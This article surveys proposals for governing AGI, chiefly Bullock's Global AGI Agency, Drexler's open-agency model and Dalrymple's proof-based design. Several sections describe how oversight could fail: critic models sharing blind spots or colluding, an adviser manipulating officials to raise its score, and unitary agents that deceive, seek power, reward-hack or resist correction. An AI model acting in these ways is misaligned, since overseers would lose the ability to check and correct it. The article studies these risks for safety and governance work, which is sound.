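# Proposals for a global AGI agency, and whether AGI should be a unitary agent or an open agency

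## Three questions about who controls AGI and how it is built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all non-physical tasks, such as research, programming, planning and management. Writers set the threshold for AGI at different levels, and the choice matters a good deal. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that building AGI has become a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. Private companies do most of the work. Some researchers think this is too risky and have designed institutions through which several states could control AGI together.

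One such design is a Global AGI Agency that would be the main controller of a single AGI. The United Nations, governments, companies and the IEEE (an international engineering association that also writes technical standards) would back it. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) combines this institution with the view that the AGI itself should be an "open agency" of separate roles rather than a "unitary agent" that plans and acts by itself.

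That proposal answers three questions at once: how engineers should organise the AI, how many projects should build it, and who should control those projects. People often argue about these as if they were one question, and the terminology adds to the confusion. An open agency is a way of organising AI systems, while a Global AGI Agency is a political institution. But *A Global AGI Agency*, the Global Governance Institute's project page for Bullock's study, uses "Global AGI Agency" for both the institution and the type of AI it governs.

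### How to organise the AI

In *The Open Agency Model*, an essay from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Drexler compares the two designs. A unitary agent has its own goals, makes its own plans and carries them out, all as one process. Popular culture has mostly pictured advanced AI this way, and so has much of the discussion of how to control it. People may be unable to read the goals and plans inside such a system, and anyone who wants to correct it has to deal with a single agent that may be both powerful and deceptive.

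An open agency divides the same work among people and separate systems. People give a goal as a prompt to several generative models, which produce text, images or plans on request. The models propose a range of plans, most of which are discarded. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people use the comparisons to choose among them. Another set of systems then carries out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. Independent monitors check the results, and their findings guide changes to the plan.

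Suppose the task is to develop a drug, one of Drexler's examples. A unitary agent would receive the goal and the money, and would decide which molecules to pursue, which laboratories to pay and what to report. In an open agency, one model might propose six research programmes and another might flag two that rest on doubtful toxicity data. A committee of people would then choose one of the other four, and the system that orders the experiments would play no part in that choice.

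"Open" here means the opposite of opaque, not that the public can download the software or that every state gets a vote. Drexler stresses that the design describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill the roles, and that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". An open agency therefore doesn't have to consist of many small, weak models. One very capable model could in principle play every part, so an open agency can count as a single AGI. A group of models that pass plans to one another loses most of the intended openness if nobody reads those plans.

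Drexler also grants that unitary agents may be efficient and harmless for narrow tasks such as driving a car or playing a board game. The dispute is about large projects that combine many skills over a long time.

Whether AGI is a unitary agent or an open agency doesn't determine who controls it. A company could run an open agency in which its own employees choose every plan, and a global body could own a unitary agent.

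### How many projects, and under whose control

"A single AGI" has to mean a single project with one chain of command over however many copies it runs, because counting individual copies would be hopeless. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the past decade held for another, effective compute, meaning chips and computing time adjusted for more efficient software, would grow by a factor of ten billion. For every AI instance that can run today, ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people.

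Another option is to build no AGI at all. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should put hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, prevent anyone from building AGI, and develop controllable AI tools instead.

If AGI projects do exist, the literature offers four main candidates for who controls them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development with one or more companies, encourage investors around the world to buy shares in them, and have government define the rules for responsible development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses a scenario in which a single state, the United States, takes direct control of AGI development. Forethought's working note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours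 a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. The fourth candidate, Bullock's, is a global body.

The table compares these designs on the three questions. "Either" marks a design that could work with a unitary agent or an open agency. One row covers the older idea that safety requires one dominant, well-behaved agent strong enough to suppress every dangerous rival. Drexler describes this idea in order to reject it.

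| Design | Organisation of the AI | Number of projects | Who controls them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock's Global AGI Agency | Open agency | One | A global body |
| Forethought's international project | Either | One | A coalition of states |
| *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* | Either | One in the United States; others possible abroad | One state |
| Bostrom's open global investment | Either | One or more | Companies, under government rules |
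| The dominant agent that Drexler rejects | Unitary agent | One | Whoever deploys it |
| Aguirre's limits on AI | No AGI to organise | None | Governments enforce the limits |

Other combinations are just as coherent. A coalition could build an open agency, or five states could each build a unitary agent and monitor the others warily.

Because the answers combine freely, an argument for one rarely supports another. Drexler's argument supports keeping plans in the open, but not having only one project, let alone involving the UN. The worry that one institution would hold too much power applies to a single project however its engineers organise the AI. Bullock therefore needs a separate argument for each of his three answers, and critics can accept one while rejecting the others.

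### The call that produced the proposal

Bullock's study grew out of a grant competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Aguirre is its executive director. Early in 2024, the institute invited researchers to design institutions for governing AGI. In its *Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI*, it asked applicants to explain how their institution would keep the world stable with no AGI projects, one, or several. Applicants could also propose a mechanism that would work for any number of projects, but the institute still wanted to know in which case it would work best.

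The institute's reasoning for a world without AGI was that nobody should run an AGI until there is a way to prove that it will not take control from humanity or cause a catastrophe. The institutional problem is then to ensure that no party cheats and to build enough trust in whoever does the checking.

A single AGI project would pose a different problem, even if the engineering were perfect. An AGI completely loyal to its operator would quickly give that operator far more power than existing states could tolerate, and they might try to destroy the system. The institute concluded that either the great powers would have to create a single AGI together or a new global institution would have to take control of it as soon as it existed. It then asked applicants how such an institution could share the benefits and resist capture by spies, special interests or blocs of states, and what would convince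 the major powers that they were not giving up too much sovereignty.

If there were several projects, somebody would have to maintain a balance of power between them. The institute's questions here were about representation: how much power an assembly of states should have relative to managers and scientists, and whether Vanuatu's vote should count as much as Japan's.

These questions concern number and control. The call did not ask applicants to choose between a unitary agent and an open agency, so Bullock went beyond it by giving an answer.

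The institute wanted designs because it thought people would assume that nobody could govern AGI globally until someone explained clearly how to do it. This is a sensible but modest reason to pay for them. A detailed design can show that an institution is conceivable and where it would break, but not whether any government would join.

In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024) announced six grants of $15,000 each for governance designs, alongside ten for research on AI and the UN's development goals. The competition's two tracks had drawn 130 entrants from 39 countries. One of the six winning designs was Bullock's agency. The others were a treaty against misaligned AGI (AGI that does not do what people intend), an international body to regulate and monitor AGI development, a network of publicly funded laboratories, a "Fair Trade" mechanism for AI, and a "CERN for AI", which would centralise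 AGI development and is named after the European physics laboratory that many states run jointly. The grants were small and the call set a deadline of 13 September for finished papers, about two months after the announcement, so the institute was paying for rough designs.

### What counts as AGI

The call set a high bar for AGI that readers could easily miss. The institute used "AGI" to mean what Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, calls artificial superintelligence (ASI): a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Realising Aspirational Futures* (Jones 2024), the institute's post announcing the competition, gave a looser description, of a system that outperforms human experts rather than every human.

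The stricter wording comes from a scale of AI capability that Legg helped to write. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade general systems by comparing them with adults who have the relevant skill, across most cognitive tasks. "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of those adults. "Expert" and "Exceptional" AGI reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and only the top level, where the system outperforms 100% of humans, is called ASI. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI, three levels below the institute's threshold, best matches many earlier definitions of AGI, though they place OpenAI's definition at the Exceptional level.

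What the new institution would govern depends on the threshold the treaty adopts. At the Competent level, it would be responsible for systems that do ordinary professional work about as well as an ordinary professional, so most of its work would concern commercial products. Under the institute's definition, it would have nothing to govern until some system surpassed everyone. That seems a strange gap, since even a model better than 98 in 100 skilled adults at most cognitive tasks would fall outside its remit.

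The number of AGI projects also depends on how AGI is defined. Aguirre distinguishes "weak" AGI, which performs tasks at an average human level, from "full" AGI, which performs essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. In March 2025 he gave models from two rival companies, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, as examples of weak AGI. Under the weak definition, the scenarios with no AGI project or just one were already out of date when Aguirre wrote, and a global agency would have to start by closing or absorbing existing projects. Under the institute's definition, states could set up the agency before the first AGI existed.

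Any fixed threshold also gets cheaper to reach. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if current trends continue. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. They warn that the trends may slow, and being able to run a model does not mean being able to train one. Even so, if the estimate is roughly right, an institution trying to limit AGI to a single project would face more potential rivals every year.

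Current systems make it urgent to decide where to set the bar. Genewein and colleagues list several recent AI achievements, all cited to OpenAI's own publications: a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. Developers have also grown uneasy. Anthropic was warning of the risks of self-improving AI and considering a pause, according to a Future of Life Institute headline of 8 June 2026.

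Even with a well-chosen definition of AGI, someone has to decide whether a system meets it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) attributes the difficulty of making effective policy partly to the lack of an empirical way to measure progress. Forethought's draft treaty defines AGI as a system, "or collection of systems", that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. This definition covers both unitary agents and open agencies. If governments could not tell whether a system met it, a committee of experts would decide. Its members would hold considerable power, since their decision would determine when the treaty's interim arrangements began.

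## Bullock's Global AGI Agency

Justin Bullock was at the University of Washington when he won the grant. In his report, he supposes that the world has already created one AGI. He finds "significant plausible benefits" in making it an open agency with a Global AGI Agency as its primary controller, but he also finds "immense challenges" and describes ten of them.

The scenario is idealised. Bullock offers it as a guide for decisions about AGI, and he lists the assumption that AGI exists as one of his report's additions to earlier work. He therefore doesn't say how the world would get from several competing companies to one AGI.

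The Future of Life Institute's call had allowed for two ways the institution could get its AGI, and the choice between them would shape the institution. If one company built the AGI and handed it over, only that company's staff would know how to run it, and the institution would depend on them from the start. If the great powers built it together, they would probably have settled the voting rules before most other states joined.

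The term "primary controller" also allows for other controllers. A state that hosted the data centres could cut off their electricity, and a company that supplied the chips could stop replacing them. The Future of Life Institute asked applicants how their institution would be physically distributed, which is partly a question about who could switch the AGI off.

### Who would back the institution

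Bullock proposes a Global AGI Agency with four elements. One is an institutional framework in which the UN, the IEEE, and a coalition of national governments and companies jointly support the agency. He wants to build on existing institutions and to give companies a formal place because they are crucial to developing AI.

The UN is an obvious choice, since almost every state belongs to it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a more surprising one, because its members are engineers rather than states. It is probably best known for the standards behind Wi-Fi, which its committees write precisely enough that a laptop from one manufacturer works with a router from another.

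This skill could be useful because treaties tend to use vague words. Anja Kaspersen, a director at the IEEE, describes the task as translating values such as fairness or accountability into "explicit, verifiable properties", according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. If states agreed that AGI must stay "under human control", inspectors would have no way to test for it. Engineers could turn it into two requirements that inspectors could test: no plan above a certain cost runs without two people's signatures, and every system halts within ten seconds of a stop command. Diplomats would still have to decide whether the two together amount to control.

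The IEEE also has a group on the organisational governance of AI, P2863. A biography of the futures researcher Glenn lists him as a member.

Other proposals have given the IEEE a smaller part. Carnegie Council (2023) described a Global AI Observatory that would need legitimacy like that of the UN's climate panel. The observatory would ideally have formal links to the IEEE and several other bodies, but it would concentrate on facts and analysis and leave governments to decide what should be done. Bullock would have the IEEE help to sponsor a body that controls an AGI. The IEEE writes technical standards, such as those for Wi-Fi, but this work is very different from controlling an AGI and gives the IEEE no power over a government that ignores its standards.

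A United Nations advisory body sounds more tentative than Bullock about an international AI agency. Its report *Governing AI for Humanity* proposes an AI standards exchange and an AI office in the UN Secretariat, but the heading for its passage on an international AI agency ends in a question mark.

Bullock's proposal also includes global collaboration and integration across the main AI powers and companies. Collaboration might involve exchanging test results, but integration could require companies to pool staff, chips and models in a common project. A single AGI would probably require that kind of integration. The institution would then have to judge the work of companies that supplied its systems and helped to run it.

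### From the grant summary to the report

The Future of Life Institute's grant summary described a rather different version of Bullock's proposal in July 2024. It was a public-private partnership led by a coalition of the United States, the EU and China, alongside major private laboratories. The IEEE and the UN would jointly house it. Governments would work more closely with technology firms, subsidise projects, evaluate models and give feedback. They would also develop uses for the public good alongside profitable ones.

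In the summary of his January 2025 report, Bullock no longer says which countries would lead. The "key AI powers" surely include the United States and China, but it is less certain that they include the EU.

The more important change is to the institution's role. In the 2024 version, governments fund and evaluate projects in partnership with companies, while in the 2025 version, an international body is the main controller of the AGI. The number of projects also seems to have changed. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI announces 16 grants for problem solving AI* lists Bullock's design as an institution to manage AGI "projects", whereas his report considers a single AGI.

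The grant summary also has nothing about an open agency, structured transparency or democratic accountability. It is only a few sentences long, so Bullock may have had all three in mind from the start.

The 2024 version would be easier to set up, because no company would have to give up its model and the agency could work with one AGI project or with ten. It would also have much less control, since a company could ignore feedback it disliked unless the subsidy was large enough to matter.

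### Accountability and access

Bullock also includes mechanisms for democratic accountability and access. Accountability concerns whether the people affected by the AGI can question and overrule those who control it, while access concerns who gets to use it. An institution could let everyone use the AGI without being accountable to anyone, or be strictly accountable to its members while they kept the AGI for themselves.

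The Future of Life Institute raises several questions that an access rule would have to settle: whether the benefits go to all of humanity or only to the states that sign the treaty, whether new knowledge follows the same rule as money, and what intellectual property rights would encourage companies to turn discoveries into products. Someone would also have to decide which discoveries should go to a private company and which should serve the common good. The institute's example is a radical intervention in the climate.

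Accountability may be harder. A vote among states would make the institution accountable to governments, and if the coalition still includes China, some delegates will represent a government that voters can't remove. Bullock lists the limitations of democratic accountability among his ten challenges, so he doesn't expect his mechanisms to fully solve the problem.

### Structured transparency

The remaining element is the AGI itself, an open agency organised around "structured transparency". Drexler's model depends on people reading the plans, and a global institution also has to decide who can read them. A plan for a new drug might contain a company's trade secrets, patients' medical records or instructions that would help someone make a poison. Letting every UN member read every plan would be reckless, but if only the institution's staff could read them, everyone else would have to trust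 the staff.

Structured transparency means using rules and technical tools to let each party see exactly the information it is entitled to. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues set out the idea in 2020 in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. One problem they discuss is copying, because you lose control over what people do with information once you give them a copy. Another is bundling, where you can't share a fact someone needs without revealing others. For example, a driving licence proves your age but also shows your address.

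They divide structured transparency into five parts:

- Input privacy means that a system can process information without revealing it to whoever runs the system. One method is to decrypt the information only inside a sealed part of a chip.
- Output privacy means that people who receive a result can't work backwards to the private information behind it. Statisticians can help by adding small random errors to the figures they publish.
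- Input verification lets people check that the information going into the process is genuine, even if they can't read all of it. A digital signature can show who supplied it.
- Output verification lets people check that a result came from the process they agreed to.
- Flow governance, or control of information flow, settles who can change the rules about who sees what. The parties could split a cryptographic key among themselves so that none of them could change the rules alone.

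Together, these could let states check on one another. For example, a government might confirm, without reading the plans, that the AGI had worked only on approved ones last month.

The parts can also conflict. If input privacy hides a request completely, nobody can examine it for signs of misuse. The institution could let a critic model read the request inside the sealed system and report only whether it was acceptable. People would then have to rely on the critic's report without seeing the request, which would make the open agency less open.

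Bullock's proposal needs both written plans and rules about who can read them. Structured transparency governs what people and institutions can see of one another's information, but it doesn't make a model's own reasoning readable. A unitary agent could work under all five protections while its goals remained hidden. An open agency could write out every plan in plain English and still show the plans to only one government.

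### One request, as an illustration

The following invented example combines the roles in Drexler's model with the five parts of structured transparency. Its details don't come from Bullock.

Suppose the health ministry of a small member state wants a new antibiotic for drug-resistant tuberculosis. It asks for three compounds ready for animal tests within nine months and limits the computing time. It also offers 40,000 patient records, on condition that nobody at the institution reads them.

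The institution first has to decide whether the ministry may use the AGI, and whether its request takes priority over requests from larger states and paying companies. This political decision would also be needed with a unitary agent. A digital signature then confirms that the request and the records came from the ministry. The records stay encrypted except inside the sealed system that processes them.

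Several models write plans, and critic models compare them. The critics might come from a different company, so that no company evaluates its own model's plans. One critic flags a plan because it relies on compounds that often damage the liver. Another flags a plan that begins by generating thousands of molecules that are toxic to human nerves, to train a filter to avoid them. The filter would be useful, but the list of molecules would help anyone trying to make a chemical weapon. A panel of people rejects that plan and chooses a slower one.

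Somebody has to appoint this panel, and the institution's founding rules would have to specify who gets a seat. A company that already sells a tuberculosis drug might want one, and so might a neighbouring state that suspects the ministry is doing weapons research.

Another system carries out the plan. It runs simulations and orders small batches of compounds from a laboratory, but it can't change the plan or exceed the budget. In the fourth month, the monitors notice an order for a chemical that the plan doesn't mention. The chemical is a harmless substitute for one that the laboratory had run out of, but the work still stops until the panel approves it.

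The ministry eventually receives its three compounds, along with evidence that the approved plan produced them. The institution publishes statistics about the trial designs, with enough random error added that nobody can identify a patient. An argument about ownership follows, because the ministry supplied the records, a company supplied the models and the institution supplied the computing time. The antibiotic could fall under either the public-good uses or the profitable uses in the 2024 grant summary.

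A year later, a bloc of states proposes letting pharmaceutical companies in every member state read all past drug plans. The proposal's success would depend on flow governance. The ministry could refuse if the founders had required consent from whoever supplied the information, but if they had let a simple majority change the rules, that majority could quickly remove the ministry's earlier protections.

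This procedure may be reasonable for one important request, but using it for every request would take a very large amount of labor. If five people each spent two hours choosing a plan, a thousand requests a day would take 10,000 hours of work, or 1,250 people working eight-hour days. A million requests a day would take 1.25 million people. The institution would have to let most requests through without a panel, so it would need a rule for separating routine requests from serious ones. Whoever wrote that rule might have more influence over the AGI than any panel member.

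### The ten challenges

The table lists the challenges that Bullock names. The questions beside them are examples of what each challenge could mean in practice.

| Challenge | What it concerns | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| International cooperation | The institution | Why would rival powers join? |
| Centralisation of power | The institution | Who could stop it from misusing the AGI? |
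| Innovation and competition | The institution | What would push a single project to improve? |
| Private-sector resistance | The institution | Why would a company hand over its most valuable product? |
| Representation and fairness | The institution | How much say do states without an AI industry get? |
| Complexity of governance | The institution | Who decides when the UN, the IEEE and the companies disagree? |
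| Technical challenges of the open-agency model | The AGI | Will the separate systems really check one another? |
| Limitations of democratic accountability | The institution | Can citizens remove anyone? |
| Security and information risks | Both | Who could steal the models or the plans? |
| Adaptability and future-proofing | Both | Can the rules and the AI's roles keep up with new models? |

Seven of the ten challenges mainly concern the institution, and only one concerns the AGI alone, so most of them would still apply if the Global AGI Agency controlled a unitary agent. The technical challenge would still apply if a single company ran an open agency and no international body existed. The institutional challenges are not necessarily harder than the technical one just because there are more of them. The institution could solve all seven of its own problems and still lose control of the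 AGI if the AI systems failed to check one another.

Security belongs in both categories. A single AGI would be an exceptionally valuable target for spies. An open agency would also produce written plans, which help overseers spot mistakes but could teach a thief a great deal even if the thief couldn't copy the models. Structured transparency might limit how many plans one corrupt official could see, but it could also make it harder for an honest official to notice a pattern across them.

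Adaptability is difficult because, as the ITU puts it, technical progress takes months while policy progress takes years. For example, a new model might be so much more persuasive than earlier ones that it could not safely write the summaries that panels use to choose plans. The institution would then have to change the AI's roles, perhaps with the agreement of the UN, the IEEE, several governments and the companies that supplied the models.

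Some of this delay would be deliberate. The Future of Life Institute wanted thorough risk assessments, rather than competition between companies, to set the pace of AI development. It compared this to drug development, where the risks have to be acceptable before work proceeds. An institution that delayed an upgrade for a year to test it would be following this approach. A company that expected to profit from the upgrade would call the same delay a failure of innovation, and both views could be fair.

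None of the ten challenges explicitly mentions a second AGI. In its call, the Future of Life Institute said a one-AGI world might involve using the AGI "to prevent the creation of more", and asked applicants about penalties and surveillance for anyone who cheated. Bullock's four elements don't clearly assign the job of preventing more AGIs to anyone, though international cooperation could be broad enough to include it. The description of *Is a Global AGI Agency Possible?*, Age of AI's podcast interview with Bullock, lists the hurdles of enforcing global AI policy among the interview's subjects. Bullock can set the problem aside because his scenario assumes that only one AGI exists, but a real Global AGI Agency would have to deal with it as soon as another company came close to building a second.

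## The case for an open agency

The idea of an open agency is older than Bullock's proposal and began as an argument about engineering. Eric Drexler, an engineer first known for his work on nanotechnology, has been developing it for most of a decade. He thinks people can get the benefits of extremely capable AI without building an agent with its own goals.

### AI as a set of services

Researchers used to picture superintelligence as a single rational agent that ranks possible futures and acts to bring about the one it ranks highest. Drexler thought this picture relied too heavily on idealised models of human decision makers. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he started instead from what AI developers do, which is to carry out research and produce systems that perform tasks for people. He describes these systems as providing "services". Translation is one of his examples. A translation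 service could outperform every human translator and draw on extensive knowledge of the world without having goals of its own.

Drexler argues that a collection of AI services could amount to general intelligence, even if people sometimes ask for a task that none of the existing services can do. Developing a new service is also a task that AI can learn, so the collection could grow to cover almost anything people wanted. He calls this "comprehensive AI services", with "comprehensive" taking the place of "general" in AGI.

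The same idea changes the usual account of runaway progress, in which one system repeatedly rewrites itself to become smarter. In Drexler's version, AI tools speed up ordinary research and development, which produces better AI tools, without any system having to modify itself. He also argues that human oversight needn't slow this down much, because people can guide and monitor basic research from outside the fast loop in which it happens. He grants that systems acting in the world raise other concerns.

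Drexler concludes that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" over services. As the technology improved, self-modifying agents would become easier to build, but there would be less reason to build one. But he writes that the safeguards that services offer "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling AGI, and that services could help someone build a dangerous agent or strengthen people who already mean harm.

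The report came out before GPT-2, and part of it was soon out of date. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a largely sympathetic critique written four years later, says that Drexler neglected foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The critique reads the 2019 report as describing a separate model trained from scratch for each job, but allows that Drexler may not have meant this. Drexler has since admitted in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025) that he had "no idea of the potential strength and generality" of large language models. His 2023 essay on open agencies rebuilds the argument around them.

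### From a goal to a factory

Drexler recommends an open agency for jobs such as building a factory. Suppose a government wants a battery factory. Officials write down what the factory should produce, what it may cost and when it must open, perhaps with rough sketches or examples of similar factories. This description is the goal, and it sits in a prompt that the officials can change whenever they like.

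An open agency can discard most of the plans it receives with little loss, because a plan does nothing until someone carries it out. Each plan has to be explicit enough for other systems to act on it. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection, so a lack of clarity counts against a plan even if nobody can say what is wrong with it.

Critic models look for faults in the plans, such as reliance on cooling water from a river that runs low every August, and the officials then choose with AI advice. If developers train an adviser to produce good outcomes, it can score well by manipulating the officials. For example, an adviser that predicts the best results from plan C can raise its score by frightening them away from A and B. In the 2019 report, Drexler proposes optimising each option on the assumption that the client picks it, and having the adviser set out the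 costs, benefits and risks of each, so that the adviser gains nothing by persuading the client to pick a particular one. He concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing", since clients often like being told what they want to hear.

Once the officials have chosen a plan, one system orders steel and another schedules contractors, each with its own budget and deadline. In Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025), these systems compete to deliver reliable results on time and within budget. The model that wrote the plan doesn't execute it, so if it had some purpose of its own, it would have to put that purpose in the written plan and get it past the critics and the officials.

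If the monitors report that the foundations cost twice what the plan allowed, the officials can revise the plan or go back to one they rejected. Drexler thinks every sensible plan includes a plan for its own revision, so correction is a routine part of the work.

Drexler considers it a strength that none of this is new. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his views, he points out that large human organisations already work this way. No single person understands everything in a space programme, yet spacecraft reach the Moon. He also claims that AI could be more stable and easier to steer in every role than employees, who have personal ambitions, though engineers would still have to build such AI.

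### Agent and agency compared

The table shows Drexler's comparison. Four of its rows concern standard problems in AI safety. Corrigibility is a system's willingness to accept correction, and interpretability is how well people can understand what it is doing. Power seeking means gathering resources or influence beyond what the task needs. Alignment is how closely what AI does matches what people intend.

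| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Inside the agent, and may include gaining power | People supply them as prompts |
| Plans | Inside the agent, perhaps unreadable and in effect secret | Several written plans, which critics compare and people choose among |
| Actions | The agent acts, perhaps against opposition | Different task-bound systems act in small steps |
| Control | People face one powerful and possibly deceptive agent | Independent monitors report problems and people revise the plan |
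| Corrigibility | The agent may defend its goals against change | A new prompt produces new plans |
| Interpretability | Descriptions of plans may be internal and opaque | Descriptions of plans are external and readable |
| Power seeking | Open-ended goals may motivate secret plans to gain power | Each task has a limit on time and money |
| Alignment | People may get one chance to set a dominant agent's goals | People keep developing and directing many systems |

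Much of the argument depends on the row on power seeking. Many researchers worry that almost any open-ended goal gives an agent reasons to acquire money and computing power and to avoid being switched off, because these help with nearly everything. Drexler agrees that this holds for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, but denies that capable AI has to be like that. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive because those without it left no descendants, whereas developers select models for how well they perform tasks. A system whose whole job is to buy steel by Friday for under £2 million gains nothing from acquiring a data centre, and it does better the less it spends.

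The case for an open agency depends on whether training produces systems whose goals stay within the task. Drexler lists reward hacking (scoring well without doing the job) and deceptive alignment (behaving well in training while pursuing something else) among the remaining risks. He calls them engineering and governance problems that high capability doesn't make inevitable. He may be right, but engineering problems can stay unsolved for a long time.

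Drexler argues that people need to understand the proposals much more than the processes that produced them. This would save a lot of work, because deep-learning models are opaque inside and may remain so. A readable plan can still contain a flaw, even one that the planning model introduced deliberately. If a critic or a person noticed the flaw, overseers could reject the plan without knowing why the flaw was there.

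In his early 2023 essay, Drexler wrote that the systems that looked most like AGI were language models, and that these were not agents seeking goals. That premise has dated, because companies have since turned such models into agents that work through long tasks by themselves. Drexler replies in the *Framework* that "agentic" products mostly organise work around tasks and don't pursue goals of their own. But he had already warned in a footnote to the essay that agents built from language models are opaque and unitary. So developers who want an open agency now have to choose it deliberately, and some will have commercial reasons not to.

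### Dividing the roles without dividing the competence

An open agency divides roles among models without limiting their competence, so its safety doesn't depend on keeping them weak. More capable models improve both the planner's plans and the critic's ability to find flaws in them.

Drexler thinks we don't have to choose between keeping AI weak and trusting it to be aligned, though many people believe we do. If the arrangement of roles catches mistakes, each model only has to do roughly what people intend most of the time. Developers can then use their strongest models as critics and monitors, which would make the safety tools as capable as the systems they check.

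Although one model could play every role, Drexler expects more variety, mainly because smaller models take much less computing to train. He explains in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that the computing needed to train a model grows roughly with the square of its size, because a larger model also needs proportionally more data. A model a tenth as large therefore needs about a hundredth of the computing. The computing budget for one model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could instead train 100 models with 50 billion parameters each, or 10,000 with 5 billion.

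The figures cover only computing. An expert in the field still has to select the training data and judge the results, and Drexler accepts that the expense of this work has held specialisation back. His example of the trend is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which one language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

If he is right about cost, open agencies will use different models in different roles even if no one is thinking about safety. If one general model remains best at everything, developers will be tempted to use it as both planner and critic. Such a system would still divide the roles, but the critic might miss the same errors that the planner makes.

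### What three critics are worth

Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose three critics examine 1,000 bad plans, and each critic misses 10% of them.

If each of the three critics misses 10% of bad plans, and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same bad plan is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

Now suppose that all three critics share half of their misses, perhaps because they learned the same falsehood from the same data. Each critic still misses 100 plans, but 50 of these are the same for all three, so those 50 get through. Each critic's other 50 misses fall independently among the remaining 950 plans, and all three miss about 950 × (50/950)³, or 0.14, of those. In total, just over 50 of the 1,000 plans get through, or about 5%.

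Each critic is as accurate as before, but together they miss fifty times as many bad plans. Adding more critics with the same blind spot barely helps. Ten of them would still miss 5% of bad plans, whereas ten independent critics would miss one in ten billion. One new critic that could spot even half of the 50 shared misses would help more than any number of extra copies.

Only a test of all three critics on the same plans can show the difference between the two cases, because each critic alone catches 90% of bad plans in both.

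Extra critics also raise more false alarms. If each critic independently objects to 10% of good plans, at least one of three critics will object to 27% of them (1 − 0.9³), and at least one of ten will object to 65%. In Drexler's design, critics advise people and don't have a veto, so somebody has to work out which objections are valid. People who hear false alarms about two-thirds of good plans will probably start ignoring alarms.

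Besides making the same mistakes by accident, critics might collude to defeat the check. Drexler's argument against this, first made in the 2019 report, resembles an argument about cartels. Collusion is easiest among a few similar parties that can talk freely, deal with one another repeatedly and succeed even if one of them defects. Designers can reverse these conditions by using many different critics with conflicting objectives, limiting the channels between them, giving them no memory of earlier cases, and making a single honest objection enough to expose the scheme. Most of this is good practice anyway, since competing proposals and varied critics also improve the answers.

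Drexler says that collusion "can readily be avoided" under such conditions, but "readily" seems too strong. The conditions can weaken oversight, because a monitor with no memory of earlier cases can't detect a pattern that builds up over six months. An organisation also has to maintain the conditions for years, even though buying the same model for every role is cheaper and simpler. Game theory can't determine whether real models make shared errors or collude, so this has to be tested by experiment.

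### Dalrymple's stricter version

Critics are fallible, so a more demanding design would rely on their judgement as little as possible. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as "davidad", outlined such a design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in December 2022, about two months before Drexler published his essay.

Like Drexler, Dalrymple separates understanding the problem, devising a plan, examining it and carrying it out, but he adds mathematics at each stage. People and AI systems write a formal world model, a precise description of the relevant part of the world, including any uncertainty about it. They state the safety requirements in the same mathematical language. AI systems then search for a plan and a proof that it meets the requirements in that model. A program checks the proof before anyone acts on the plan.

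*Safeguarded AI* is the May 2026 thesis of the British research programme that grew out of Dalrymple's work. In it, Ammann writes that a requirement might limit how much an action raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For example, a new control system for an electricity grid might be required not to raise the chance of a national blackout this winter by more than one in 100,000.

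A certificate is evidence that a system meets a requirement. Certificates are useful because they can be very hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a huge number may be hopeless, for example, but anyone can multiply two numbers to check a proposed answer. Ammann's main example is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a ball rolling around a bowl. If engineers can show that this quantity always falls until the system reaches a stable state, they know the system will settle down and don't have to simulate every path it might take. An AI can search for such a function, and a small, trusted checker can confirm the answer. The AI's honesty doesn't matter, because a false certificate fails the check.

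This avoids the problem of shared blind spots for anything the mathematics covers, because the result doesn't depend on three critics noticing a flaw. The difficulty is then getting the world model and the requirements right. A proof that the grid is safe means little if the model leaves out ice on the power lines. Ammann accepts that as proofs multiply, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. Modelling a grid is already hard, but a battery factory also involves suppliers, voters and trade unions, and nobody knows how to model them in a way that would support a proof.

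The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has backed the programme with £59 million. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme's political aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should only be deployed through such gatekeepers.

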